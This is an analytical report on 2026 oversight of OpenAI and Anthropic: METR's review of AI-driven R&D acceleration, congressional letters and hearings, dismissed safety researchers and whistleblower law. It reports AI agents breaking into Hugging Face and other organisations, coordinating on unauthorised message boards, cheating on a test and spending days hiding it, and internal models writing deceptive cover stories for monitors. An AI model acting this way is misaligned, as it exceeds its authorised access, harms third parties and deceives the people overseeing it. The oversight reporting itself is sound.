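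- METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, which was a subjective estimate. Anthropic's own staff did not agree on the share.
- In informal polls, staff put their own speed-up from the best internal model at about 12 times on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since a researcher who codes faster may still have to wait for a training run.

METR disclosed that Anthropic had made redactions, which keep readers from narrowing these ranges themselves. The redacted material includes forecasts of how future models will perform and, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the analysis of what might slow further acceleration. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

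Anthropic's reason for the redactions is that the evidence could help other developers speed up. That concern is serious, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, because the redactions protect its commercial lead. Outsiders cannot tell which purpose a given redaction serves.

### What the August risk report left out

Because METR had access to the private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, it found a difference from the public version that no scorecard could have found. In the public version, Anthropic put the acceleration in the pace of progress at less than a factor of 2, and its policy sets a threshold at 2. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was only just below 2, and it added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

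METR calculated from the private report's figures that one of the indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold by then.

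The public report was narrowly accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, and Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic also leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July. But a company that privately considers it plausible that it has crossed its own warning threshold should say so publicly. Anthropic could have done this in one sentence without revealing anything useful to a competitor. Readers learned that Anthropic considered this plausible on 5 November, almost four months after the date the assessment covered, and only because Anthropic had let METR read the private version.

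### What Anthropic told investors

Five days later, Anthropic announced in a document for investors that it had met the threshold. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and American law requires a company to file a registration statement, called an S-1, before doing so. The company must describe the main risks of buying its shares. Investors can sue if the document misstates a material fact or is misleading because it omits one. A fact is "material" if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Once its shares are trading, the company must update its account of the risks in regular reports.

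These rules don't require companies to disclose safety information for its own sake. A company has to disclose a risk to public safety only as far as it could matter to investors, for example through lawsuits, new regulation or delayed products. It doesn't have to publish its test results or forecasts. The Securities and Exchange Commission also doesn't vouch for the contents of filings. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the commission has not assessed the document's accuracy or adequacy.

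Even so, the threat of lawsuits seems to make companies think more carefully about what they disclose. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the same passage. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened and added that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so a reader who followed only the company's safety publications could have missed the news.

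The dates don't show whether METR prompted this. Three days before METR published, Anthropic had already warned that the threshold was close. But METR had been working inside the company since August, so its findings could have influenced Anthropic earlier. Anthropic may equally have been responding to its own new data, its lawyers, or the commission's staff, who routinely comment on draft filings.

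Anthropic also gave a different basis for its decision. METR had mostly measured past acceleration, while Anthropic relied on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Its policy allows this, because it can declare the threshold met if it either observes or expects a doubling. The rule is sensible, since by the time faster progress shows up in benchmarks, the research behind it is already done. But Anthropic did not tell investors which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. The material it had kept out of METR's report included its forecasts of future models' performance, so the public cannot see the main evidence for its conclusion.

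An investor who thinks the filing is misleading can sue, but probably only after losing money. It would be quicker for Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report and everything else the company knows about the acceleration, as the journalist Kelsey Piper proposed and Mowshowitz supported.

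## Congress questions OpenAI and Anthropic about the 2026 hacking incidents

Members of Congress had been sending Anthropic and OpenAI written questions for about three months by the time Piper proposed a subpoena. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had done the same at three other organisations. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that models from both companies had taken unsanctioned actions involving outsiders during its own tests.

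No lawmaker prompted the first of these disclosures. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, five days before OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible. Anthropic began reviewing its test records two days after OpenAI's announcement, and found an incident from April that it had missed for about three months.

### From private meetings to public letters

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, visited the Senate on 29 July. He met Raphael Warnock, a Democrat, and Bernie Moreno, a Republican, and was due to meet Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee. *OpenAI's Sam Altman discusses rogue agent and new AI models* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the meetings were mainly about OpenAI's upcoming models, and that Altman said he had discussed the hack "a little bit". He also said he supported legislation to slow AI development, according to Semafor's *Altman says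 he supports AI regulation* (2026). The senators may have learned something useful, but the public cannot check what Altman told them in private.

On 31 July Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, asked OpenAI for a briefing on how the models had got past the safeguards and why the company had not noticed sooner (House Homeland Security Committee, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). Campaigners wanted a more public process, and Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), dated the same day, urged Congress to open an investigation immediately.

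Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, sent three letters on 10 August. In one, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), 19 members in all, asked Speaker Mike Johnson to arrange open hearings at which the chief executives of the largest AI companies would testify under oath. Johnson was unlikely to agree. He had met Altman in June, called the meeting very good and productive, and described a "light touch" approach to regulation, according to Stanciuc. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that in mid-September he was still playing down his own role and favouring a "partnership" with AI companies.

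Casar and Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, led the letters to the two companies. Representative Casar (2026) and 28 colleagues sent OpenAI 23 numbered questions, many in several parts, and he and 21 colleagues sent Anthropic 17. The lawmakers asked both companies to publish the incident logs and to answer the questions by 24 August.

### The strongest and weakest questions

The lawmakers based some of their best questions on the companies' own documents. They asked how OpenAI had classified the models in the Hugging Face incident under its safety framework, when and by whom, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the test began. They also asked about a model that OpenAI had released in February and rated high risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI had left out certain safeguards against misalignment that the framework prescribed, reasoning that the model could not act on its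 own for long periods. The lawmakers asked what OpenAI would do now that its models clearly could.

Anthropic had described its incidents as operational failures rather than alignment failures, because the models had wrongly believed that their internet access was simulated. Its published evidence for this belief seemed to be the reasoning that the models wrote down during the tests, but Anthropic's own researchers had found that such reasoning often leaves out what drives a model's behaviour. The lawmakers therefore asked whether Anthropic had tested for the belief in other ways, such as by examining the model's internal activity or rerunning the tests with some details changed. Better test environments might solve much of the problem if the belief was real, but if it was an excuse the model had produced, Anthropic would have a more serious problem with the model itself.

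Other questions were much weaker. The lawmakers asked both companies to commit to safeguards that would "guarantee" that nothing similar happened again, which no careful company could promise. They also asked whether the companies would keep pursuing AI that improves itself before such safeguards existed. That question was fair, but it concerned future policy more than the incidents. In September, Casar agreed to sponsor the House version of Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. This legislative goal is a reason to check his verdict on the companies' answers, though it doesn't make his questions unfair.

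### What the companies answered

OpenAI published a detailed incident report on 26 August, two days after the deadline, and replied to Casar on 31 August. Anthropic replied on the day of the deadline. On 2 September Casar (2026) told OpenAI that its response was "insufficient", and he told Anthropic the same in a separate letter. He asked both companies for full answers by 15 September.

The table sets six of the requests beside the results, based on Casar's account of the replies.

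| Request | Company | Result | What the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the logs publicly | Both | Left out | OpenAI pointed to published reports and a conference talk |
| How many times had models reached the internet without authorisation during training or testing? | OpenAI | Answered in part | A footnote acknowledged earlier activity in May and June, without a count |
| Did Anthropic learn of its incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure? | Anthropic | Answered in substance | It began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement |
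| Had there been other incidents, and how could Anthropic be sure it had found them all? | Anthropic | Answered in part | It had reviewed 141,006 test runs, but did not fully explain what they covered |
| Was there evidence for the models' false belief beyond their written reasoning? | Anthropic | Answered in part | It described follow-up experiments but said little about the results |
| How many times in the past year had an internally used model acted outside its authorised limits? | Both | Left out | No count |

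Casar mentioned no reason from either company for withholding the logs. Publishing them in full could expose the victim's data or show others how to repeat the attack. The lawmakers knew that some of the weaknesses might still be open, because they asked whether anyone had fixed them. These are good reasons to redact the logs or hand them over in confidence, but not to refuse altogether. Casar could have made refusal harder by also offering to read the logs confidentially, as Byrne later did with METR's report on Anthropic.

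OpenAI had already shown that it could share some records under restrictions. It let METR and Redwood Research examine the Hugging Face incident, and they published their findings on the same day that OpenAI published its own report. According to Casar, the reviewers had six days of supervised access, did not see everything the models had produced, and could study only the period from 26 June to 13 July. The models had first reached the internet without permission on 26 May. Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator from Connecticut, cited a newspaper report that the data covered only one week. On either account, the reviewers could not examine how the problem began. They said it was an open question whether the incident was part of a broader pattern.

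Anthropic's omissions about earlier incidents may be the most important, because even a detailed account of three incidents doesn't show how common such behaviour is. Casar said Anthropic had not fully explained which period, models and kinds of test its 141,006 runs covered. Three incidents in that many runs would be very few, but that rate would be much less reassuring if most were short tests in which a model had no chance of reaching the internet. Anthropic also did not address how often its models had exceeded their limits in everyday use inside the company, where outsiders are even less likely to notice.

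Casar was not entirely fair to Anthropic. He said Anthropic had not fully answered a question about the scope of the 141,006 runs, but in August he had asked more generally how it knew that it had found everything. He also wrote "we ask again" before asking whether anyone had noticed anomalous activity in the test environments before 23 July, but the August question he cited was whether anyone had warned Anthropic of the risk. Both new questions were reasonable, but he had not asked them in August.

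OpenAI's reply left similar gaps. Casar had asked whether the company had identified every unauthorised action its models took, and found no answer. By 9 September, outside researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Blumenthal wrote that the agents had used the site for weeks to communicate with each other and that, according to the researchers, OpenAI seemed to have known about the site by June and cut off access. If so, OpenAI could have told Congress in August. Blumenthal sent the company seven more questions, including whether it had restricted what METR and Redwood could see and why it hadn't disclosed its agents' use of other websites.

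### How much the letters brought out

Most of what OpenAI gave Casar was already public. Besides its July announcements, it had published a post on 4 August about tests run by outside evaluators, given a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 6 August and released its full report on 26 August. It referred Casar to the talk, the report, the METR and Redwood review, and technical reports from Hugging Face and the software company JFrog. It also told him it was building a system to shut models down automatically after severe problems. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) notes that OpenAI had already described this work in its report.

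The report disclosed a substantial amount, including facts that embarrassed OpenAI. In late May, an internal team had noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board and going online without permission, but had not understood the implications. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests in July. On 19 July its security staff noticed something odd, and the next day they linked it to the break-in at Hugging Face. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* summarises this timeline and the changes OpenAI announced. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its frontier models while it worked on security, and committed to monitoring models' written reasoning more widely. It also reported that the safeguards on its released products made models more than a hundred times less likely to compromise computer systems.

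The report therefore answered much of Casar's first question, about the timeline. In his follow-up, he named nine points that OpenAI had left open, but said that Anthropic had failed to fully answer most of its questions. OpenAI had published most of its answers before it replied, so this difference does not show that it was generally more open with Congress.

OpenAI might have published the same report without the letter. In August, a spokesperson said the company was doing a thorough review with outside advisers and would publish the findings and share a technical report with the relevant authorities, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. State officials were also demanding information at the time, and Hugging Face could publish its own account regardless of what OpenAI did. The letter may have encouraged OpenAI to include more detail, but the timing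 alone is weak evidence for that.

Casar's letter probably got more information from Anthropic. Anthropic had published an account of its three incidents on 30 July, but the lawmakers found that its only evidence for the supposed false belief was the models' own written reasoning. In its reply, Anthropic described follow-up experiments, including some that tested the belief. It also wrote that one model had recognised that its action would be a real attack if its environment were real, but had "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". Casar thought this strengthened the case for other kinds of evidence. He was right, because a model that reasons its way out of a correct conclusion may be dangerous even if its final belief is sincere.

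Anthropic announced on 31 August that it would investigate further and work with METR on an independent review. Casar asked the company to publish METR's findings in full, along with a report as detailed as OpenAI's, and to say when it would do so. He could use OpenAI's report as a standard for Anthropic, just as people who grade model cards can use one company's good card to judge the others.

Even an incomplete reply can help the people who ask next. OpenAI confirmed in a footnote that there had been earlier activity, and Casar could list exactly what the reply left out. But he had no legal power to demand the rest, so he could only ask again and publicise the gaps.

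### A Republican chairman joins in

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had more power to demand answers because he chairs the Senate homeland security subcommittee responsible for disaster management. He opened an investigation with a letter to Altman dated 9 September, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI faces US Senate probe into Hugging Face hack*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he demanded answers to 16 questions and a wide range of documents by 1 October. Hawley called OpenAI "reckless" for not taking more drastic action once its researchers knew that the agents were out of control. He also complained that the company had "redacted many important details" from its report.

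CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* reports that Hawley asked for internal communications and the reasoning behind decisions by OpenAI's leaders. This was a sensible request because OpenAI had already published the main events, so the most valuable evidence left was about its decisions, such as who let the tests resume in July and what those people knew. A company can polish an account it writes months later, but emails from the time may show that a manager overruled an objection.

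"We conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report," OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said in ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). He added that the report covered what OpenAI had learned and how it was strengthening its security. The report did cover both, but Evans's statement didn't address Hawley's complaint about the redactions or explain why OpenAI had withheld the logs.

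On 10 September, Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator from Maryland, asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information they needed to assess the risks of OpenAI's models. He had no more power than Casar to compel this, but his request was better in one respect, because agency staff could study sensitive records without publishing them and would probably understand a technical log better than most members of Congress. The public would still have to rely on the agencies to report what they found.

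The Next Web described the pressure before Hawley as coming from Democrats and state officials. This overlooks Ogles, who had signed a joint request for a briefing almost six weeks earlier. But Hawley went further by opening a formal investigation, and his position gave him several advantages over Casar:

- He could schedule a hearing himself, while Casar had to ask the Speaker.
- He had a plausible route to a subpoena, through either a vote of the members or the consent of the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, Andy Kim, who was also worried about AI incidents.
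- Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly give materially false information to an investigation that a committee or subcommittee conducts under its authority. It probably doesn't cover answers to a letter that members send on their own.
- OpenAI could not dismiss the investigation as an attack by the minority party.

OpenAI could lawfully leave Hawley's questions unanswered because his letter was not a subpoena. A subpoena might also have faced a challenge over jurisdiction, since a breach at an AI company does not obviously fall under disaster management. Hawley would presumably answer that the same behaviour could cause a disaster if the target were a bank or a power company, a danger he raised in his letter.

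### The hearing without Altman

Hawley held a hearing on 30 September, the day before his deadline. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Hawley told the hearing Altman had declined an invitation to testify. Altman had met senators in private two months earlier. At a public hearing, he would have faced questions he had not chosen, and senators could have pressed him if he avoided one.

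Senators instead heard about the incident from Chris Painter, METR's president, who testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 helped compromise Hugging Face. He said the agents had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide the cheating.

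Painter was a well-informed witness, but he could not substitute for Altman. He could not explain why OpenAI's managers had made their decisions, and his organisation had seen only the records that OpenAI let it see. METR and Redwood had already published the figures of 1,200 and 700 in August, but the hearing gave his account a much larger audience, which can help build support for a law even if it brings out few new facts.

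Much of the discussion was about what Congress should do next. Hawley argued that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. Other senators disagreed about whether stricter safeguards would help China overtake American companies. Kim said that policymakers did not know the full scale of such incidents because companies might never report many of them. Casar had asked both companies for this information in August, but neither had provided a count.

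### Compulsory demands from outside Congress

State officials had meanwhile gone further than Congress. On 3 August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the incident and told it to preserve the evidence. Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall, who had joined that letter, announced a subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). The Next Web counted 16 requests in it, six with almost the same wording as the earlier letter. Marshall also wanted the names of everyone at OpenAI who had raised a safety concern. By mid-September, 42 attorneys general had opened a broader investigation.

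Alabama Attorney General Marshall subpoenaed OpenAI on the day that the deadline for Casar's voluntary request expired. The subpoena, issued under Alabama law, ordered OpenAI to appear on a set date with the documents. A single state official could therefore compel OpenAI to produce documents, which 29 members of Congress could not do. But an attorney general usually collects documents to decide whether to bring a case, so the public may see them late or not at all. The subpoena's demand for names can help investigators find witnesses, but employees may be more reluctant to write down a concern if their names could end up in a legal file.

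The day before the hearing, a private group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a California court, alleging that it had broken the state's computer-access law. The group did not seek damages but asked for an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", though it acknowledged that the breach was serious. If the case goes far enough, the group could ask the court to make OpenAI produce records of the incident, including the logs it did not give Casar.

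## OpenAI employees' warnings and the lawmakers who took them up

In August 2026 Casar and his colleagues had to base their questions on what the companies and outside reviewers had already published. Employees know about things that companies rarely publish, such as the terms of a contract or a warning emailed to an executive. A lawmaker who hears about one of these can ask about it specifically, which makes it much harder for the company to answer with a general statement about how seriously it takes safety.

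### The exit agreements and the 2024 letter

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from ever criticising the company. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. After journalists published these terms, OpenAI said it would drop them.

That July, OpenAI whistleblowers said they had filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to The Washington Post's *Senate Democrats Demand OpenAI Detail Efforts To Make Its AI Safe* (2024). They alleged that the company's severance, nondisclosure and employee agreements were illegal because they could penalise workers for taking concerns to federal regulators. The commission's rules bar companies from impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to it.

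The Post also reported that OpenAI had sped through safety testing of its GPT-4 Omni model to meet a May launch date, despite employees' concerns about the schedule. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch "was stressful for our teams", according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024).

Five senators led by Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, wrote to Altman on 22 July. Democrats controlled the Senate at the time, but the letter had no more legal force than Casar's would have two years later. The copy from Sen. Schatz's office (2024) sets a deadline of 13 August. The senators' main questions were:

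- Would OpenAI honour its promise to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research?
- Would it commit to not enforcing non-disparagement agreements, and remove any other terms that could punish staff for raising concerns?
- Would it let independent experts assess its systems before release, and let government agencies test its next foundation model?
- What misuse and safety risks had its staff observed after releasing its latest models?

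The question about employee agreements was the strongest because the senators knew such terms existed and could ask OpenAI to drop them. The last question was much weaker because OpenAI could choose which risks to mention, and nobody outside the company would know what it had left out.

Stephen Kohn, a lawyer for the whistleblowers, thought the requests were "not sufficient" to undo the chilling effect on staff, and called for hearings and an investigation. Other lawmakers also wrote letters that August. They included Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, and two Massachusetts Democrats, Warren and Trahan, who asked about OpenAI's protections for whistleblowers.

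### Which promises OpenAI kept

OpenAI replied to the senators by 1 August, well before the deadline, and Altman summarised its position in a post on X. He made three concessions, though at least one was already in place.

Altman confirmed that OpenAI had cancelled the non-disparagement terms and its right to take back equity. It had already done this in May, so the senators mostly got it to repeat a promise. OpenAI seems to have kept that promise. Three researchers it dismissed in 2026 publicly criticised the company about a week after their dismissal, which would have been very risky under the old terms.

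The promise about computing power is much harder to check. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to controlling AI much smarter than people. It gave the work to a "Superalignment" team, which it later disbanded. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote when he left in May 2024 that it had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Altman now said that the 20% covered safety efforts across the whole company. This made the promise easier to keep, because OpenAI could count routine work on the safety of its products. OpenAI does not appear to have published figures showing whether it reached 20% under either definition.

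The senators worded their question poorly by asking about 20% of OpenAI's "computing resources", which by 2024 was probably much more than 20% of what the company had secured a year earlier. A former member of the team could have suggested a better question, such as how much computing power the team had requested and how much it got.

OpenAI kept its third promise, at least at first. Altman had said the company was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next foundation model. OpenAI and the institute signed an agreement that August, and the American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model before its full release in December. The negotiations had probably begun before the senators wrote, so their letter may have affected when OpenAI announced the agreement more than its decision to make one.

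### Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

The warning that reached the most people came from Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

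Coxon had spent three years at the two companies, only four months of that at Anthropic, and he gave up his Anthropic equity when he left (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). The lost equity is a reason to think he was sincere. Four months is a short time to judge a company, but several current employees backed him. The most senior was Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling systems smarter than the people who build them (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

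Hubinger's reply was more useful to lawmakers than Coxon's resignation because it was an admission about the company's readiness from someone whose job was to know. A lawmaker could have asked Anthropic to confirm it or produce the plan, but most of the response in Congress was about legislation. Solender counted dozens of members, mostly Democrats, who called for urgent action. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted his bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI.

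House Republican leaders showed no sign of urgency, and the House had only four working days left before the election. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who made such extreme predictions usually undermined their own credibility. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited the resignation with uniting Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune behind a bill on safety testing. One report is weak support for that claim, and the push for such rules had begun before Coxon resigned.

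New York City Council Speaker Julie Menin asked Coxon to testify at a hearing on 5 October, while the council was considering a package of AI bills. Representatives of some of the largest AI companies were due at the same hearing, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). This is a good arrangement because council members can question company representatives about an insider's claims on the same day.

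### The warnings missing from OpenAI's reply

Coxon mostly warned about where the industry was heading. Three weeks later, two OpenAI employees gave lawmakers much more specific information. Months before the Hugging Face breach, they had emailed top executives because they were worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The New York Times made the emails public on 29 September in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

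The employees also told the newspaper that no extra security measures followed, according to the passage Marcus (2026) reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. The reporters had seen the messages themselves, so there is good evidence that the warnings existed, but the claim about security measures rests on the employees' word.

The emails make OpenAI's published account of the breach look incomplete. That account implies that staff simply missed the signs in May, but the emails suggest that executives also knew of a weakness in monitoring and chose to keep to the schedule.

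The employees' warnings also give investigators specific documents to request. When Hawley requested OpenAI's internal communications on 9 September, he had to describe a broad category of documents, and a company can dispute such a request or take months to complete the search. Investigators can now ask for two employees' emails and the executives' replies.

### Why OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers

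In the same week, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety or alignment. There is no public evidence that any of them had sent the emails, but campaigners suspected retaliation, as the headline of Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) shows.

The table gives the researchers' side, based on their posts quoted in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and on their open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*).

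| Researcher | Relevant work | Reason for dismissal, by their account | Their response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balesni | Helped investigate the Hugging Face breach; worked with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable | Spoke too much to outside safety organisations | Never shared the company's intellectual property; removed sensitive details from material before sharing it |
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR during its review of the breach | The way he communicated with METR | Tried to follow the policies as they then stood; OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing |
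| Wang | Co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe | Accessed an executive's email | Had been given access for recruiting and had asked for its removal; opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

OpenAI said "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It told NPR that all three had broken the rules more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave NPR, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

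OpenAI reportedly dismissed the three researchers after checking their personal phones. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company found they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. Many people use this setting for ordinary privacy, but it would also have kept OpenAI from checking what the researchers had shared. State attorneys general had also told the company in August to preserve evidence about the breach.

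The two accounts agree on more than the public argument suggests. The researchers accept that they were in close contact with outsiders, that Balesni shared edited material and that Wang opened the email, but they deny that any of this was misconduct. The main disagreement is about the rules. OpenAI calls them clear, but Korbak and colleagues wrote that the company was still developing its policies for the breach investigation while that investigation was under way.

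OpenAI could largely settle this by publishing the policies and the dates it adopted them, which shouldn't require revealing anything confidential. Until then, outsiders can't tell who is right. A company does need to control what its staff share, but OpenAI dismissed METR's main technical contact about a month after METR published an embarrassing review. Unless OpenAI explains what he did wrong, other employees will probably be more cautious about helping reviewers, even if the dismissal was justified.

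The researchers asked OpenAI to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They also wanted clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations and was still committed to bringing in evaluators.

### The October letter

Twenty House Democrats, led by Casar, sent Altman a letter on 29 October asking for answers to 11 sets of questions by 13 November. According to Constantin, the lawmakers asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

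The lawmakers used the leaked emails to check OpenAI's earlier answers, and pointed out that its reply of 31 August had not mentioned the two employees' warnings. They were right to treat the omission as serious, because the warnings were about how OpenAI monitored models during testing, and Congress was asking how models had escaped from a test. OpenAI couldn't be expected to list every complaint from its staff, and the omission doesn't mean it lied. Without the employees, the lawmakers would probably never have found the omission.

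One of their demands was too broad. They wanted Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, but that includes exact instructions for getting past a safeguard. A promise limited to reports to governments and approved evaluators would have been easier to defend, and OpenAI would have found it harder to refuse.

OpenAI had already paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and the lawmakers wanted the pause to last until independent oversight was in place. On the day of the letter, OpenAI announced that it had replayed the Hugging Face incident with new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. A replay is an easier test than a live incident because the engineers knew what to look for. Still, the result supports the two employees, because it suggests better monitoring could have given OpenAI time to stop the attack.

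No answer from OpenAI had become public by early December, three weeks after the deadline. It may have replied privately, but the public still doesn't know what the researchers are supposed to have shared or why the August reply left out the warnings.

### Unnamed employees at both companies

In late November, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some employees wanted to keep such models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Several also felt executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

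All of these sources were unnamed, which is understandable because the dismissals at OpenAI had happened less than two months earlier. Two dozen is a large number of sources for a report of this kind, but Mills did not say how many worked at each company, and some worked at neither. Worried employees are also more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so the report is better evidence that the debate exists than of how many people hold each view.

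In their replies, the companies did not dispute the main point. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

Four senators responded within about a day, according to *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026). Mark Kelly wanted independent examiners inside the companies, and Bernie Sanders wanted a pause in advanced AI development. Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until the following year. Van Hollen also urged Congress to act.

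The senators did not ask the companies any questions in these statements, although the report contained material for good ones. Mills wrote, for example, that the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a deceptive "cover story" for the people monitoring them. A senator could ask each company which models had done this, in which tests and how often. A named employee with documents would make such a question harder to avoid, but that employee would need protection from dismissal.

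### What protects an employee who speaks out

Most American employers can fire people for any reason the law does not specifically forbid. An employee of an AI company who reports a danger is therefore protected from being fired only if a statute covers the employee, the subject of the report and the person who receives it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of frontier developers who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide a way to report anonymously inside the company.

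The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Earlier drafts also included contractors and unpaid advisers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments for narrowing who qualifies and weakening safeguards that critics had sought. Safety staff do get a right to sue, so "illusion" is too strong for them, but it is fair for many of their colleagues. Coxon worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, and might not have qualified.

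Even safety staff lose this protection if they tell someone the law does not list, such as an outside evaluator, a journalist or the public. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak for how he communicated with METR, as he says it did, SB 53 would probably not help him. An older California law protects employees in any job who report suspected lawbreaking to the government, but a company can take serious risks with AI without breaking a law.

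The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal securities law, protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. They may report it to any member of Congress, including one in the minority. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company went public in November. It would cover an employee who reasonably believed that Anthropic had misled investors about a danger, but not one who only thought a model was unsafe.

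Grassley introduced a broader federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025 with support from both parties, including from Schatz and Hawley. It would protect employees and contractors who report a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if the company had broken no law. It would cover reports to regulators, Congress or their own managers, and a company could not make them waive this right. The bill does not cover reports to evaluators such as METR either.

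Congress does not appear to have passed the bill. The House Democrats asked Altman for a promise in October, and they would have had less need to do so if federal law had already protected his staff. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

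## Canada summons OpenAI after the Tumbler Ridge shooting

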